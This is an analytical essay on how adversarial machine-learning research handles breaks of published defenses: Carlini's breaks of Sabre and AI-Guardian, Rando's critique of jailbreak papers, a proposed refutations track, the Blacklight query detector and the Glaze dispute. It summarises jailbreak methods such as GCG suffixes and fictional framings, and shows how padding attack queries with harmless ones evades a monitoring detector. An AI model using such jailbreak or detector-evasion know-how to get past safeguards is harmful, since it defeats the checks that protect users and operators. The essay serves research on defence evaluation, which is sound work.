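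A well-tested narrow claim should be publishable. Carlini complained in 2020 that conferences kept rejecting good papers of this kind and said he would rather see people do "something incremental, well". At least one of the nine papers from ICLR 2018 is an exception. The researchers behind cascade adversarial training used a strong attack on their own defense and reported only 16% accuracy, for input changes of a size at which standard adversarial training kept over 70%. ICLR accepted the paper, and Athalye and colleagues could not push the defense's accuracy below what the paper reported.

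The adversarial training paper by Chen and colleagues also needed to show only that its classifier did better than existing adversarial training under the same strong attacks, not that it would resist every attack. The compressive-sensing paper could have led with its proofs about image recovery and treated the classifier's accuracy as a preliminary result. Both papers would have been less exciting, and a reviewer might still have found them too minor for ICLR. That is a legitimate reason to reject a paper, provided the reviewer states it.

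Eykholt and colleagues give a good example of a limited claim. They tested a detector that stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when two are suspiciously similar. Against projected gradient descent on an adversarially trained classifier, it caught 93 of 100 attacks. When they let the attacker put 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack queries, it caught 75. With longer gaps, the attacker almost always succeeded. The claim that the detector makes attackers send many more queries is specific, and other researchers can check it, even though a reviewer who wants a defense that stops everyone would reject this one.

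Finally, a review should distinguish between a lack of evidence that a defense is robust and evidence that it isn't. The compressive-sensing reviewer wrote that the method gives networks no "real robustness", which is a claim that it fails. But the reviewer's reason, that attacks on it are hard to design, supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody had tested it properly. In the adversarial training case, too, the reviewer's request implied that the evidence was incomplete, not that the defense had failed.

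Either finding can justify rejection, because anyone who claims that a defense works has to provide the evidence. But the authors need to know which finding applies. They can run the missing tests and resubmit if the evidence is incomplete, but if someone has a working attack, the authors should repair the defense or give it up.

Reviewers can follow these rules and still be strict with defenses. With k-Winners-Take-All, such a reviewer would have noticed how short the paper's own attack was and asked for a longer one that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. Tramèr and colleagues' result suggests that this test would have shown the defense to be weaker than claimed. If a team can't run the requested test in time, ICLR's public reviews at least let later attackers find the request.

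## Publishing a break and correcting the record

After a conference publishes a defense, nobody there is responsible for checking whether it works or warning readers if it doesn't. A researcher who breaks the defense has to find somewhere to publish the result. Conferences reward breaks that teach a general lesson, but a reader about to rely on a particular defense mainly needs to know that somebody has broken it.

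### What earns credit

A researcher who breaks a single defense usually writes it up as a short preprint, a paper posted online without peer review. Carlini's *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability)* (2019) is an example. AmI is a detector meant to catch adversarial images. Carlini built on the code its developers had released and tested the detector with images made without regard to how it works. When the attack aimed for any wrong label rather than a specific one, the detector caught none of the images, so AmI made the classifier no more robust. This result is useful to anyone considering AmI, but a reviewer would find little novelty in it.

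*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, published at ICML 2018, traced its seven breaks to gradient masking, so readers could look for the same fault in new defenses. Two later papers, one on thirteen defenses and the other on twelve, also drew lessons from many breaks.

This preference makes sense for a conference with limited space, but it can delay corrections. Suppose an attacker breaks one defense a month and saves the results until there are ten. The first break then waits nine months, and the average break waits four and a half. The attacker could post each one immediately, but every extra write-up takes time and brings almost no credit.

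Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, said he had broken more than 30 published defenses. He thought hundreds of other people, perhaps thousands, could do the same, and he was surprised that dozens of them weren't racing to do so. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke a new adversarial example defense from one of the four top security conferences before he did. The offer is partly a joke, but researchers may get little other reward for breaking a single defense.

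### Rando's case against most new jailbreak papers

Attackers can also get credit for papers that teach very little. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay that ICLR accepted as a poster, Javier Rando argues that this is true of most new jailbreak papers. He compares the field to the years when research groups competed for the highest score on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

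Rando thinks the early jailbreak papers were valuable. They showed that a model trained to refuse harmful requests could be prompted to comply. Researchers then found new ways to attack models at scale, such as GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of text to add to a request. Strings found on one model often worked on others. But many later papers try a variation of an existing attack on a model already known to be vulnerable and report a success rate a few points higher. The most common examples put the harmful request in a new fictional scenario.

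As evidence, he points out that researchers who test robustness still use the original GCG and not its slightly improved successors. If the improvements mattered, researchers would probably use them. But they may be using GCG out of habit. Nasr and colleagues found that defense authors rely too heavily on generic algorithms, so an attack's popularity among them is weak evidence that it is the best one available.

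Rando's other comparison is with buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and an attacker uses the excess to take control. After a famous article explained the technique, the influential papers found fundamentally new ways to exploit the weakness or showed how to defend against it, and security researchers didn't write hundreds of academic papers that each presented one more overflow.

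The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out what happened to the other overflows. People kept finding them and reported them to software makers and in public catalogs of vulnerabilities, where anyone using an affected program could look them up, so security researchers didn't need an academic paper for every break. Researchers who break published machine learning defenses have no equivalent catalog, so if conferences rejected every minor break, many would be hard to find.

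Rando proposes several tests for a jailbreak paper at a main conference. The paper should attack a model or defense that someone claims is robust, using requests that the developer's policies forbid. An attack that reliably got past Circuit Breakers, for example, would qualify. The paper should not repeat a known weakness with a new story or encoding. It could also look at new kinds of systems, such as agents or models that take images as well as text. If a developer has blocked one attack, Rando sees little value in showing that a small change gets around the block, because researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

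Rando also records objections that colleagues raised:

- Researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help decide what is worth doing. Rando agrees, but he still thinks it helps to ask the question before starting a project.
- Small improvements bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to something bigger. He largely accepts this too, though he would rather those people worked on problems where their efforts could make more difference.
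- Deployed systems are getting harder to break. He accepts that, but he credits mostly the complexity and secrecy of commercial products. Researchers have still broken all of them in one way or another, and the secrecy makes progress harder to measure.

The second objection seems the strongest. A student's first jailbreak paper may add little to the literature but still teach them how to attack a model, and the field is short of people who can do that. Rando also gives no count of jailbreak papers, so "most" is the impression of someone who knows the field well.

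His tests are reasonable for deciding what deserves a conference paper, but they work less well for deciding what needs doing, since somebody has to check whether a patched defense works even if the answer is predictable.

### Sabre and its repairs

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted Sabre, an image defense, for its 2024 meeting. Carlini saw from the paper's graphs that something was wrong. The developers reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change every pixel by half its range. Such an attacker can turn every image plain gray, leaving the classifier to guess among ten digits, so its accuracy can't exceed about 10%.

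In one experiment, Sabre was more accurate under attack (94%) than without one (83%). The developers explained that Sabre removes noise from the images. Carlini replied that in that case, leaving the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

He then broke three successive versions of the code.

| Version of Sabre | What was wrong | What Carlini changed | Result |
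|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | The test attack used a rough substitute for a gradient it should have computed | One line | 0% robust accuracy |
| First repair, which added a rounding step | The test attack had no substitute for the gradient that the rounding blocked | One line | Broken again |
| Second repair, a patch of about 300 lines | Carlini's post gives no details | Disabled one line | 0% robust accuracy |

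When Carlini reported the first bug, the developers said their code release had been incomplete and posted a new version with a component that their paper didn't describe. They said the component wasn't fundamental to the method and that they had left it out of the paper for lack of space. Carlini pointed out that the component can't be what stops the attack unless Sabre needs it, in which case the paper should have described it.

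After the second break, the developers said another adjustment was necessary for one of their datasets. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks asking for code or a description and received neither. He asked the conference's program chairs for help but got no new information. On May 6, two weeks before the conference, he published his account. The developers sent the new code later that month, and he broke it by disabling one line. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) is a preprint describing the breaks, which he revised on May 27 and July 1.

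Most of this account comes from Carlini, and the developers may have had good reasons for the delay. He accepts that tidying code for release can introduce bugs. The technical results don't depend on whose account is right, since anyone with the code can change the same line. The reviewers had approved a paper that described none of the later additions, so even a repair that worked would have been a different defense from the one they accepted.

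Each break required changing only one line, but the correspondence continued for at least nine weeks after Carlini sent the second break. He called the first attack "entirely uninteresting" and said the third taught nothing new. Under Rando's tests, the repeat breaks would earn no credit, but without them readers might have believed that the developers had fixed the problem.

In the same post, Carlini criticizes a defense from the previous year's conference. He doesn't name it, but the description fits AI-Guardian, which he broke in 2023 with the help of a language model. The developers of the defense he describes reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change every pixel by 2.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other. The developers also reported that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of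 an image couldn't fool the classifier, although almost all the handwritten digits lie entirely within that area.

The AI-Guardian case suggests that if a language model can write much of the attack code, most of the work of correcting the record may shift to checking the result, corresponding with the developers and getting readers to notice. Automation helps much less with those tasks.

### A claim too vague to refute, and a refutation with errors

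Sabre's developers made claims precise enough for Carlini to contradict, but InstaHide's creators didn't. InstaHide is a method of scrambling private images so that someone else can train a model on them without seeing them, and it won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize. In a blog post that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, Carlini objected that its creators called the algorithm private "without ever saying what that means". He argued that nobody could write a paper claiming to break it, because a break has to contradict some definition of privacy.

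Carlini and eight co-authors attacked InstaHide, but they first had to write their own definitions of privacy. This makes extra work for attackers and lets a scheme's creators answer that they never promised that kind of privacy. A reviewer or a prize committee could much more easily ask for a definition before accepting the work.

Researchers who report breaking a defense can also be wrong. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed an image defense in the preprint "Ensemble everything everywhere". Jie Zhang and colleagues reported that the defense wasn't robust. They later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims, as Schaeffer and colleagues recount. The revision doesn't show that the defense works, since a smaller drop in accuracy can still be a break.

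A break can contain errors. Adversarial images prove that a defense is broken only if the attacker ran the real defense with the right settings and kept every image within the permitted distance. If the defense makes random choices, an image that fools the classifier once may fail on the next try, so attackers can overstate their success by counting only the attempts that worked.

Zhang's group was right to find the mistake and change the paper. Until then, anyone who believed the first version had faulty evidence for dismissing a defense. A reviewer might have caught the errors, but might equally have missed them, as many reviewers have missed errors in defense papers.

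### Why comments, blogs and preprints fall short

A journal editor can retract a paper or attach a correction to it. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board with that power. These conferences can't force authors to withdraw a paper after acceptance, and authors rarely do so voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake. A critic therefore has to publish the correction elsewhere and hope that readers of the original paper find it.

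ICLR at least allows public comments on the page where a paper's reviews appear, but few people read the comments and they carry little weight. In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer used this option to argue that a submission's authors had suppressed evidence against their claims. The area chair rejected the submission but was overruled, and the conference chose the paper as a spotlight.

Blogs and social media reach more people, but the debate then depends partly on how many followers each side has, and it can turn personal. The original authors also have an advantage, because their paper has passed peer review and the criticism hasn't. They can deny everything and wait for people to lose interest. Other critics never write up their findings. One researcher found that a paper had compared its new training algorithm with a badly tuned rival, but only posted this on Twitter, saying the research community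 wouldn't value a paper about it.

Preprints are easier to find and cite, but they don't change the status of the paper they criticize. "Privacy for Free", which won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022, said that condensing a dataset could protect the privacy of the people in it. Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr replied in a preprint, without peer review, that the method was no more private than a naive alternative and that the supporting theorem assumed something stronger than what it proved. The paper still has its award and its place in the peer-reviewed proceedings.

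A critic who publishes in a reviewed outlet may still get little attention. *Distill*, an online journal, published a response to a well-known paper on why adversarial examples exist. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the response has 2% as many citations as the original. Even a widely read response would usually have fewer citations than a famous paper, so a better measure would be the share of later papers relying on the original that also mention the response.

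Schaeffer and coauthors admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal and that most of the stories probably have another side. Schaeffer himself was a party to the ICLR dispute. Their main point doesn't depend on the anecdotes, because anyone can check whether a conference links its papers to later refutations. The large machine learning conferences generally have no procedure for adding such links.

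### A track for refutations and critiques

In June 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. It would be a separate part of the conference, with its own reviewing rules, for papers that challenge earlier research. The proposal appeared in the NeurIPS 2025 position paper track.

Conferences sometimes accept critical papers in their main tracks and have given some of them awards. The proposal's supporters think these papers are harder to get accepted there than they should be. Reviewers may not care about the criticized paper, and so not care that it failed, or they may have ties to its authors. Unlike with an ordinary submission, reviewers should also check whether the original authors know about the objections and have had a fair chance to answer them. Hiding the critics' names may be impossible if the evidence includes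 a public exchange about the code.

Under the proposal, the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes, as journals do with corrections. The original authors would take part in the review, and reviewers would judge submissions by four criteria:

| Criterion | What Schaeffer and colleagues ask for |
|---|---|
| Correct and rigorous | Evidence that reviewers can check for themselves |
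| Substantive | Problems with a paper's central claims, methods or assumptions, not disputes over small details or credit |
| Constructive | Corrections or better practices, with no attacks on people |
| Significant | A real change in what the field believes, with more weight for critiques of influential work |

The last criterion would limit how much the track helped with defenses. Most broken defenses are not influential, and a new one hasn't had time to become so. If Carlini had submitted his Sabre result in the week the conference published the defense, reviewers could have judged the result correct but insignificant. Two years later, when others had built on Sabre, the same result would have scored much higher. Schaeffer and colleagues complain elsewhere in the proposal that critics speak up only after flawed work has done its damage, and this criterion would give critics a reason to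 wait. A conference could avoid that by treating any paper it had accepted as important enough to correct.

Reviewers could also misread the constructive criterion as requiring a critic to offer a repair. Under the proposal, a correction counts as constructive, and someone who breaks a defense has corrected the record whether or not they know how to build a better one.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider the objection that existing options are good enough because the most important critiques already get into main tracks. They answer that the field also needs an orderly discussion of ordinary errors. They also consider the worry that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, perhaps even organized campaigns against well-known researchers. Its criteria are meant to keep those out, and the original authors could publish a response.

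Critics also make mistakes, as they did with "Ensemble everything everywhere". For this reason, Schaeffer and colleagues want strict reviewing, possibly with several rounds of exchange between critics and reviewers. That would help, but refutations would need the same scarce reviewers as the defense papers.

They also wrote a sample submission critiquing a paper that ICLR 2025 had selected for a full talk. After reviewing the paper's evidence and running new experiments with its code, they concluded that the evidence didn't support its central claim. The sample shows that a critique of a single paper can be substantial, but it gives little evidence about whether enough people would write them.

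### What NeurIPS has adopted

NeurIPS hasn't created the proposed track for 2026, but it has added or widened three options that cover some of the same ground.

| Option at NeurIPS 2026 | What it invites | Where an accepted paper appears |
|---|---|---|
| Main track, "Negative Results" type | Papers that mainly explain a negative result | NeurIPS proceedings |
| Evaluations and Datasets track | Research on evaluation, including audits and stress tests of earlier evaluations | NeurIPS proceedings |
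| Reproducibility track | Tests of claims that other researchers have published since 2025 | A journal, with a presentation at NeurIPS |

The first is a label that authors choose when they submit. NeurIPS (2026) asks for papers that help people understand a negative result, so a bare report that a defense fails probably wouldn't be enough.

The NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track may suit breaks better. It replaces the Datasets and Benchmarks track, which Schaeffer and colleagues had cited as a precedent for giving neglected work its own reviewing standards. NeurIPS now invites critical analyses there and says submissions need not outperform earlier work. A paper showing how a faulty test made a defense look robust would fit. But NeurIPS welcomes negative results only if they bring new insights, and Carlini himself said the last Sabre break had none.

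NeurIPS's new reproducibility track comes closest to the proposal. It grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR 2018 to get researchers to repeat published experiments. The organizers acknowledge in the track's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, that the field's usual emphasis on novelty makes reproducibility studies hard to reward. They count a careful failure to reproduce a result as a contribution.

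However, reproducing a result is different from breaking a defense. A researcher who runs a defense's original test code may get the accuracy reported in the paper even if the test attack was too weak to support the claim of robustness. But the organizers say they want studies that test the limits of a claim, so a break could qualify if its authors presented it as such a test.

The rules in NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* would exclude many breaks. The original paper must date from 2025 or later and come from a top machine learning conference or journal. Sabre is too old, and a strict reading would also exclude it because it appeared at a security conference. Authors must first get their study accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that reviews papers year-round. The acceptance deadline was September 30, for a conference that opens on December 6. Someone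 who broke a defense from NeurIPS 2025 would therefore present the result at least a year after the defense appeared, though they could post a preprint much sooner.

NeurIPS describes the track as an experiment and plans to announce the accepted papers on October 7, 2026, so nobody can yet say whether attackers will use it. The calls for the two tracks don't mention linking a critique to the original paper or giving its authors a part in the review. Those features of the proposal would most help a reader who finds a broken defense in the proceedings and doesn't know about the break.

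### From a working attack to a corrected paper

An attacker should first reproduce the published result with the developers' own code, as Carlini did in his recorded break. Once the attack works, the attacker should run the finished images through the original code again and check that none exceeds the permitted change. If the defense makes random choices, each image should be run many times.

The next step is to send the developers the attack code and some of the images. It helps to ask whether the attack fits their threat model and whether the attacker has tested the version that their paper describes. The message should also give a publication date. In ordinary computer security, people often wait months to publish so that a company can protect its customers. Few academic defenses have customers, so four to six weeks seems long enough.

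If the developers respond with a repair, the attacker doesn't have to break that too before publishing. The defense paper's claim is about the version it describes, and the claim that a repaired version works is a new one that needs its own description and tests. So Carlini could have published his first Sabre result without waiting for any later code. Testing the repairs made his case more convincing, but it also let the developers' delays hold up the correction.

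The attacker should release the attack code and identify the exact version of the defense it breaks. Carlini's first two changes to Sabre were short enough to print in full in a blog post, so readers could check them without trusting him. Releasing code also makes the attacker's own mistakes easier to find.

The write-up should include the developers' reply or state that they didn't send one. Many replies will confirm the break, as most did when Tramèr and colleagues wrote to developers in 2020. If the developers disagree, they should say whether they dispute the experiment or think the attack falls outside their threat model. Readers can check the first objection by running the code and the second by reading the original paper.

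Finally, the original paper needs a notice of the break. The developers can add one to the first page of their preprint, and at ICLR anyone can leave a comment beside the reviews, but only the conference can change the official page. The conference could link to the break and record whether the developers have confirmed it, disputed it or not replied, without deciding who is right. This would take a program chair a few minutes per paper, and a student who looked up the defense would learn about the break before spending months building on it.

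## Judging whether breaking defenses discourages building them

People who say that breaking defenses discourages researchers from building them may be making any of three complaints. Some say that reviewers hold defenses to a stricter standard than attacks. Others say that authors expect humiliation, or fear that someone will publish a break before they can repair the defense. Still others say that the field rejects useful defenses because they offer only partial protection. Reviewers do hold defenses to a stricter standard, although part of the difference is unavoidable. There is much less evidence that this standard, or the fear of a break, has driven anyone out of defense research.

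### Generous assumptions for attackers, strict ones for defenders

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers allow attackers almost any capability but give defenders very few tools. In the usual test, the attacker can query the model without limit, and measures a company might take outside the model, such as blocking the account, don't count as defenses. The IBM Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing models, lists 31 defenses against evasion, all of which either change the model or filter its inputs. So authors build only defenses that count in the test, and reviewers expect them to be nearly perfect. After a decade, the field's main practical advice is still adversarial training.

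The attack on hospital records is Eykholt and colleagues' main example of this generosity. They doubt that the attacker could know so much of the access log, and they ask how a nurse would get hold of a detector that the hospital's IT staff presumably run, then query it many times without anyone noticing. Someone in the IT department might manage both, but that person could bypass the detector entirely.

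The attack also works much less well when the attacker knows less. With the full log, the request for the target record escaped detection 77% of the time, and the extra requests meant to disguise it always did. With a partial log, those rates fell to 70% and 25%, so most of the extra requests were detected. Even that test assumed the partial log was accurate. USENIX Security published the paper in 2023, and Eykholt and colleagues say its flaws are typical of attack papers. They picked the example themselves, so it shows that reviewers sometimes accept such flaws, but not how often.

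Attackers outside universities seem to use cruder methods than researchers do. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of phishing websites, in which attackers got past a detector by blurring or cropping images and misspelling words. None of them used a published attack algorithm. In another case, fraudsters in China fooled a tax system's facial recognition by feeding it fake video through a modified phone. These cases are a good reason to study the whole system around a model, but a weaker reason to test defenses less strictly, because criminals don't need sophisticated attacks while simple ones work and may adopt better ones if defenses improve.

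The objection to unlimited querying also depends on the product. A hospital has no reason to let staff query its detector, but a company that sells access to a model has to answer its customers' queries. Eykholt and colleagues accept that black-box attacks are a reasonable assumption when a company sells such access.

### Catching an attacker who is still preparing

An attacker usually finds a working adversarial image by sending the model many slightly different versions of the same picture. Eykholt and colleagues tested how easily a defender could notice this, using an adversarially trained image classifier as the target. Projected gradient descent took about 7 rounds on average to fool the classifier, and Square Attack, a black-box method, took about 15 rounds and 72 queries. Both attacks succeeded in all 100 trials when there was no monitoring.

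The researchers then added Blacklight, the detector that compares each query with the last 50, and varied how many harmless rounds the attacker put between attack rounds.

| Harmless rounds between attack rounds | Projected gradient descent: caught, out of 100 | Square Attack: caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 87 |
| 7 | 86 | 84 |
| 15 | 80 | 81 |
| 35 | 75 | 67 |

These published results stop at 35 rounds, where the two attacks succeeded in 25 and 23 trials, so the claim that longer gaps almost always work goes beyond them. It is still plausible, because the detector no longer stores the previous attack query after 50 harmless ones. An attack of 15 rounds has 14 gaps, so hiding it would take about 700 harmless queries, which cost very little on a free service. However, the attacker has to guess how many queries the detector stores, and guessing too low triggers an alarm.

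The results for projected gradient descent probably make the detector look better than it is, because an attacker with a copy of the model can run this attack privately and submit only the finished image. Square Attack is a fairer test, but even a black-box attacker can send ordinary queries, train an imitation of the model on the answers and attack the imitation. Eykholt and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it. They also found no false alarms in three collections of images and voice commands, the largest with 117,577 images, but a live service would probably have some because real users sometimes send the same photo twice.

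The experiment shows how two imperfect defenses can work better together. Blacklight caught projected gradient descent in 93 of 100 trials when the classifier had adversarial training, but in only 59 when it didn't. The training forced the attacker to take more steps, which made the attack easier to detect. Testing either defense alone would not reveal this benefit.

But conferences do sometimes accept defenses that watch the attacker's behavior. Blacklight appeared at USENIX Security in 2022. Two years earlier, a paper on a similar detector was co-written by Carlini and David Wagner, two of the three researchers behind the threat model that Eykholt and colleagues criticize.

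### Other reasons attacks may be easier to reward

Zhang points to disadvantages for defense research, including novelty and durability, that would remain even if every attack paper had a realistic threat model. Other researchers often see a defense as a temporary repair, while an attack can keep its prestige after the weakness is fixed because researchers learned something from it about how models fail.

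Zhang's example of unequal cost is attacks that copy a neural network using physical measurements of the hardware running it. Researchers can carry out these attacks in a laboratory with off-the-shelf equipment, but preventing them may require redesigned chips. A university group can publish the attack but usually can't manufacture the defense. Companies may have working defenses but have little reason to publish them, so defense may look weaker in the literature than it is.

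Defenses can also interfere with each other. A method that makes a model more robust may make its training data easier to extract, so reviewers can ask about that too. Attack papers can often rely on easier conditions than defense papers. In gradient inversion, an attacker reconstructs private training data from the updates that participants send while training a shared model. These attacks tend to work best when each update comes from a single example, but reviewers expect a defense to work under much more varied conditions.

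Some of this difference is fair, because defense papers usually make broader claims and so need more evidence. Poor testing of attacks is harder to excuse. Zhang cites a survey that found weak methods in many papers on membership inference against language models. Reviewers could be stricter with those papers without lowering the standard for defenses.

Zhang also answers two objections. One is that the field still needs attack research because nobody can defend a system before understanding how it fails. Attacks have indeed mapped the main weaknesses, and some attack studies have shown a threat was smaller than earlier papers claimed. Zhang accepts this argument for new areas but finds it less convincing for adversarial examples, membership inference and model copying, which researchers have studied for years. The gap between attack and defense papers widened as the field matured, when it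 should have narrowed if attacks were only an early stage.

The widening gap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Zhang measures it as a difference in the number of papers. If a field grows from 12 attack papers and 10 defense papers a year to 120 and 100, the gap grows from 2 to 20, but the ratio stays the same. The argument about mature areas is more persuasive and doesn't depend on that trend, though it applies less to attacks on AI agents, which are much newer.

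The other objection is that deploying existing defenses matters more than publishing new ones. Many defenses slow a system down, make it less accurate or require new hardware. Zhang agrees that deployment may be the main obstacle in some areas and that the field should reward engineering and maintenance too. But if defenses exist only inside companies, other researchers can't learn which ones work. Zhang leaves open how to change the incentives.

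### Why attackers say they do it

In *Why I attack* (2024), Carlini says he attacks systems mainly because it is fun, since he likes solving puzzles and a defense is a puzzle. In 2020 he admitted that a "pretty big part" of the reason for breaking thirteen defenses was that someone was wrong on the internet. These motives aren't noble, but they have no bearing on whether a defense works, because anyone can run the resulting attacks.

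He also gives a public reason, that nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he added that people who know an attack is easy seldom write that up in a paper. Someone therefore has to do it for everyone else's benefit.

Carlini doesn't expect authors to do all of this themselves. He said it is hard to start wanting an idea to fail after six months of wanting it to work. Companies employ separate teams to attack their products for this reason. In academia, outside attackers do the same job, although the authors didn't hire them and can't choose when the results appear.

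Breaks can also help people who build good defenses. If nobody attacked published work, k-Winners-Take-All would still look like one of the best defenses of 2020, and a more careful paper with a lower score would look worse. Adversarial training has gained credibility by surviving attacks, much as the AES cipher did. A defense can't earn that trust unless capable people attack it, and they won't keep doing it if the field treats every attack as hostile.

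Having a defense broken is still unpleasant for its authors. Carlini acknowledges that some people take it personally, and says that "the people who are worth being friends with won't mind". That is easier for an established researcher to say than for a student whose first paper has just failed in public. Attackers can at least tell the authors directly, so they don't learn about the break from social media. Carlini says that he and his colleagues have told authors about their attacks since 2018, partly to check for mistakes. This also gives authors a little time to prepare a correction, which reduces the risk of being scooped. Eykholt and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of how the field treats defenses, cite AI-Guardian as a defense that improved after its authors and attackers worked together.

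Carlini also accepts partial protection. In 2020 he wanted conferences to accept good defenses with narrow threat models. In the 2025 interview he defended a jailbreak competition run by Anthropic, whose main aim was to stop any single jailbreak from working on every question. He said attackers would still find individual jailbreaks, but it would help if people couldn't simply copy one that works everywhere. He said "partial progress is still progress", as long as nobody mistakes it for a full solution. The dispute over Glaze was largely about whether users would make that mistake.

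### The dispute over Glaze

Someone with a few pictures by an artist can train an image generator to produce new pictures in the same style. Glaze is a free tool that tries to prevent this. Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago, which also developed Blacklight, released it in March 2023. Glaze makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it online, so that a model learns the wrong style from it. On their website, the developers give the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks almost unchanged to a person but like a modern abstract work to a model.

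The Glaze website says that cropping, compressing or adding noise to a picture won't break the protection. It also says that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that a future method could expose pictures that artists have already protected. The developers keep the code private to make adaptive attacks harder.

An earlier attack, IMPRESS, appeared at NeurIPS in 2023. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that they had tested the attackers' code and found several limitations. They objected that IMPRESS did little against the protected work of lesser-known artists, and that its developers had relied on automated scores instead of asking people.

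Hönig, Rando and colleagues designed the study in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) with those objections in mind. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they trained one generator on 18 protected pictures and another on unprotected ones, then had both produce images from the same ten descriptions. Five people compared each pair of images and chose the one with better quality or a closer match to the artist's style. They should choose the image from the generator trained on protected pictures about half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

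| Condition | How often people preferred the image made from protected art |
|---|---|
| Perfect protection | About 0% |
| Glaze, upper limit implied by its developers' own study | 10% |
| Glaze, with ordinary training and no attempt to remove it | 30% |
| Glaze, after "noisy upscaling" | 40% (median artist) |
| No protection | 50% |

The 30% result is the most damaging to Glaze's claims, because the researchers got it before trying to get around the tool, using only a standard training program that differed slightly from the one in the developers' tests. Noisy upscaling adds random noise to a picture and then cleans it with an existing image program. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply to it.

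Glaze still had some effect for the median artist, and it protected some artists much better than others. Artists can't tell in advance how well it will protect them. Online workers judged the imitations because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that might show the tools' limits. A few artists did agree that the imitations of their own style had succeeded. Professional artists might notice differences that the workers missed, but customers might miss them too.

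The two sides disagreed less about disclosure than their public argument suggested. Hönig and colleagues sent their results to the tools' developers before publishing. Glaze's developers publicly thanked them for testing the tool rigorously and disclosing the attack responsibly. They confirmed that the attack significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They also said it often damaged the picture, especially faces and detailed textures, though they later acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better images than their own reconstruction of it. They announced that they would release version 2.1, with extra protection against the attack, the same day.

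Carlini says his team didn't wait for a repair to Glaze because an update can't protect pictures that someone has already downloaded. A copyist can keep them until a better attack appears. Every day of delay would also let more artists post work with protection that his team already knew how to remove. When the owner can fix a flaw for everyone, he thinks attackers should allow time for that. He gave OpenAI 90 days to fix a flaw that exposed ChatGPT's training data. As a student, he kept quiet for four years about a serious flaw in his university's enrollment system because students had no choice but to use it.

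This is a good argument for publishing quickly, but the harm is greater than it implies. An artist whose pictures are already online faces more potential copyists once the method is public. Others could have found the attack because it used existing tools, but some people who would never have looked for it could now read about it. Even so, artists deciding whether to post new work needed the warning, and the developers had at least seen a draft.

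Carlini wrote his essay after Zhao criticized him on a public Discord server with 15,000 members. Carlini says Zhao thinks he doesn't care about improving security. In their formal reply, the developers were much more polite and identified the real disagreement, which was about partial protection.

In that reply, Glaze's developers argue that virus scanners and spam filters are useful though imperfect. They say that artists understand the risk and will update their pictures when a new version of Glaze appears. They describe the attack paper as saying that imperfect protection is worse than none. The paper makes the narrower claim that artists who trust a weak tool may end up worse off by posting work they would otherwise have kept private.

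Both sides could be right about different artists. An artist who must post pictures to find customers gains from any protection, as long as the small visible changes to the art are acceptable. An artist who posts only because of Glaze may end up worse off. Neither the paper nor the reply reports how many artists are in each position, though a survey of users could have. The comparison with virus scanners only partly holds, because updating a scanner protects the computer from then on, while updating Glaze does nothing for copies that other people have already saved. A clear warning and a realistic success rate for each style of art would help users more than abandoning the tool or continuing to say that added noise can't break it.

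Zhao's group kept working on Glaze after the break and said it was planning a stronger version. The attackers got academic credit too, since ICLR published the paper by Hönig and colleagues in 2025. Other researchers have also attacked Nightshade, a related tool that corrupts what a model learns from a picture. The University of Cambridge reports that a method called LightShed detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and removed them. LightShed's developers presented it as a call for better protection, not an attack on the tools. But a tenured professor with a popular tool can survive a public break more easily than most researchers, so Zhao's persistence is weak evidence of what students do.

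### What would count as evidence of discouragement

Eykholt and colleagues write that harsh reviewing "may discourage" authors, and Zhang infers a problem with incentives from counts of published papers. Neither paper includes a survey of researchers, a yearly count of defense submissions or a record of who left the area. Their arguments make discouragement plausible but don't establish that it happens.

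The easiest measure is the share of submissions each year that propose defenses. The raw number could rise even as interest fell, because conferences have grown so much. The share should include defenses for every kind of model, so that a researcher who moved from image classifiers to language models isn't counted as having given up. Carlini's 2020 estimate of 50 to 100 defense submissions per conference suggests that many researchers kept working on defenses after the ICLR 2018 breaks. Without comparable figures for other years, it doesn't show whether interest was rising or falling.

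Another study could compare researchers whose defense had been broken with researchers whose similar defense nobody had attacked, and count how many in each group published another defense within three years. If the true figures were 35% and 50%, the study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four large projects that together broke 42 defenses might supply enough people for the first group if each paper had four authors. But coauthors often decide together whether to work on another defense, so the study would need more people than that. It would also have to account for the many students who leave research for industry regardless of what happens to their papers.

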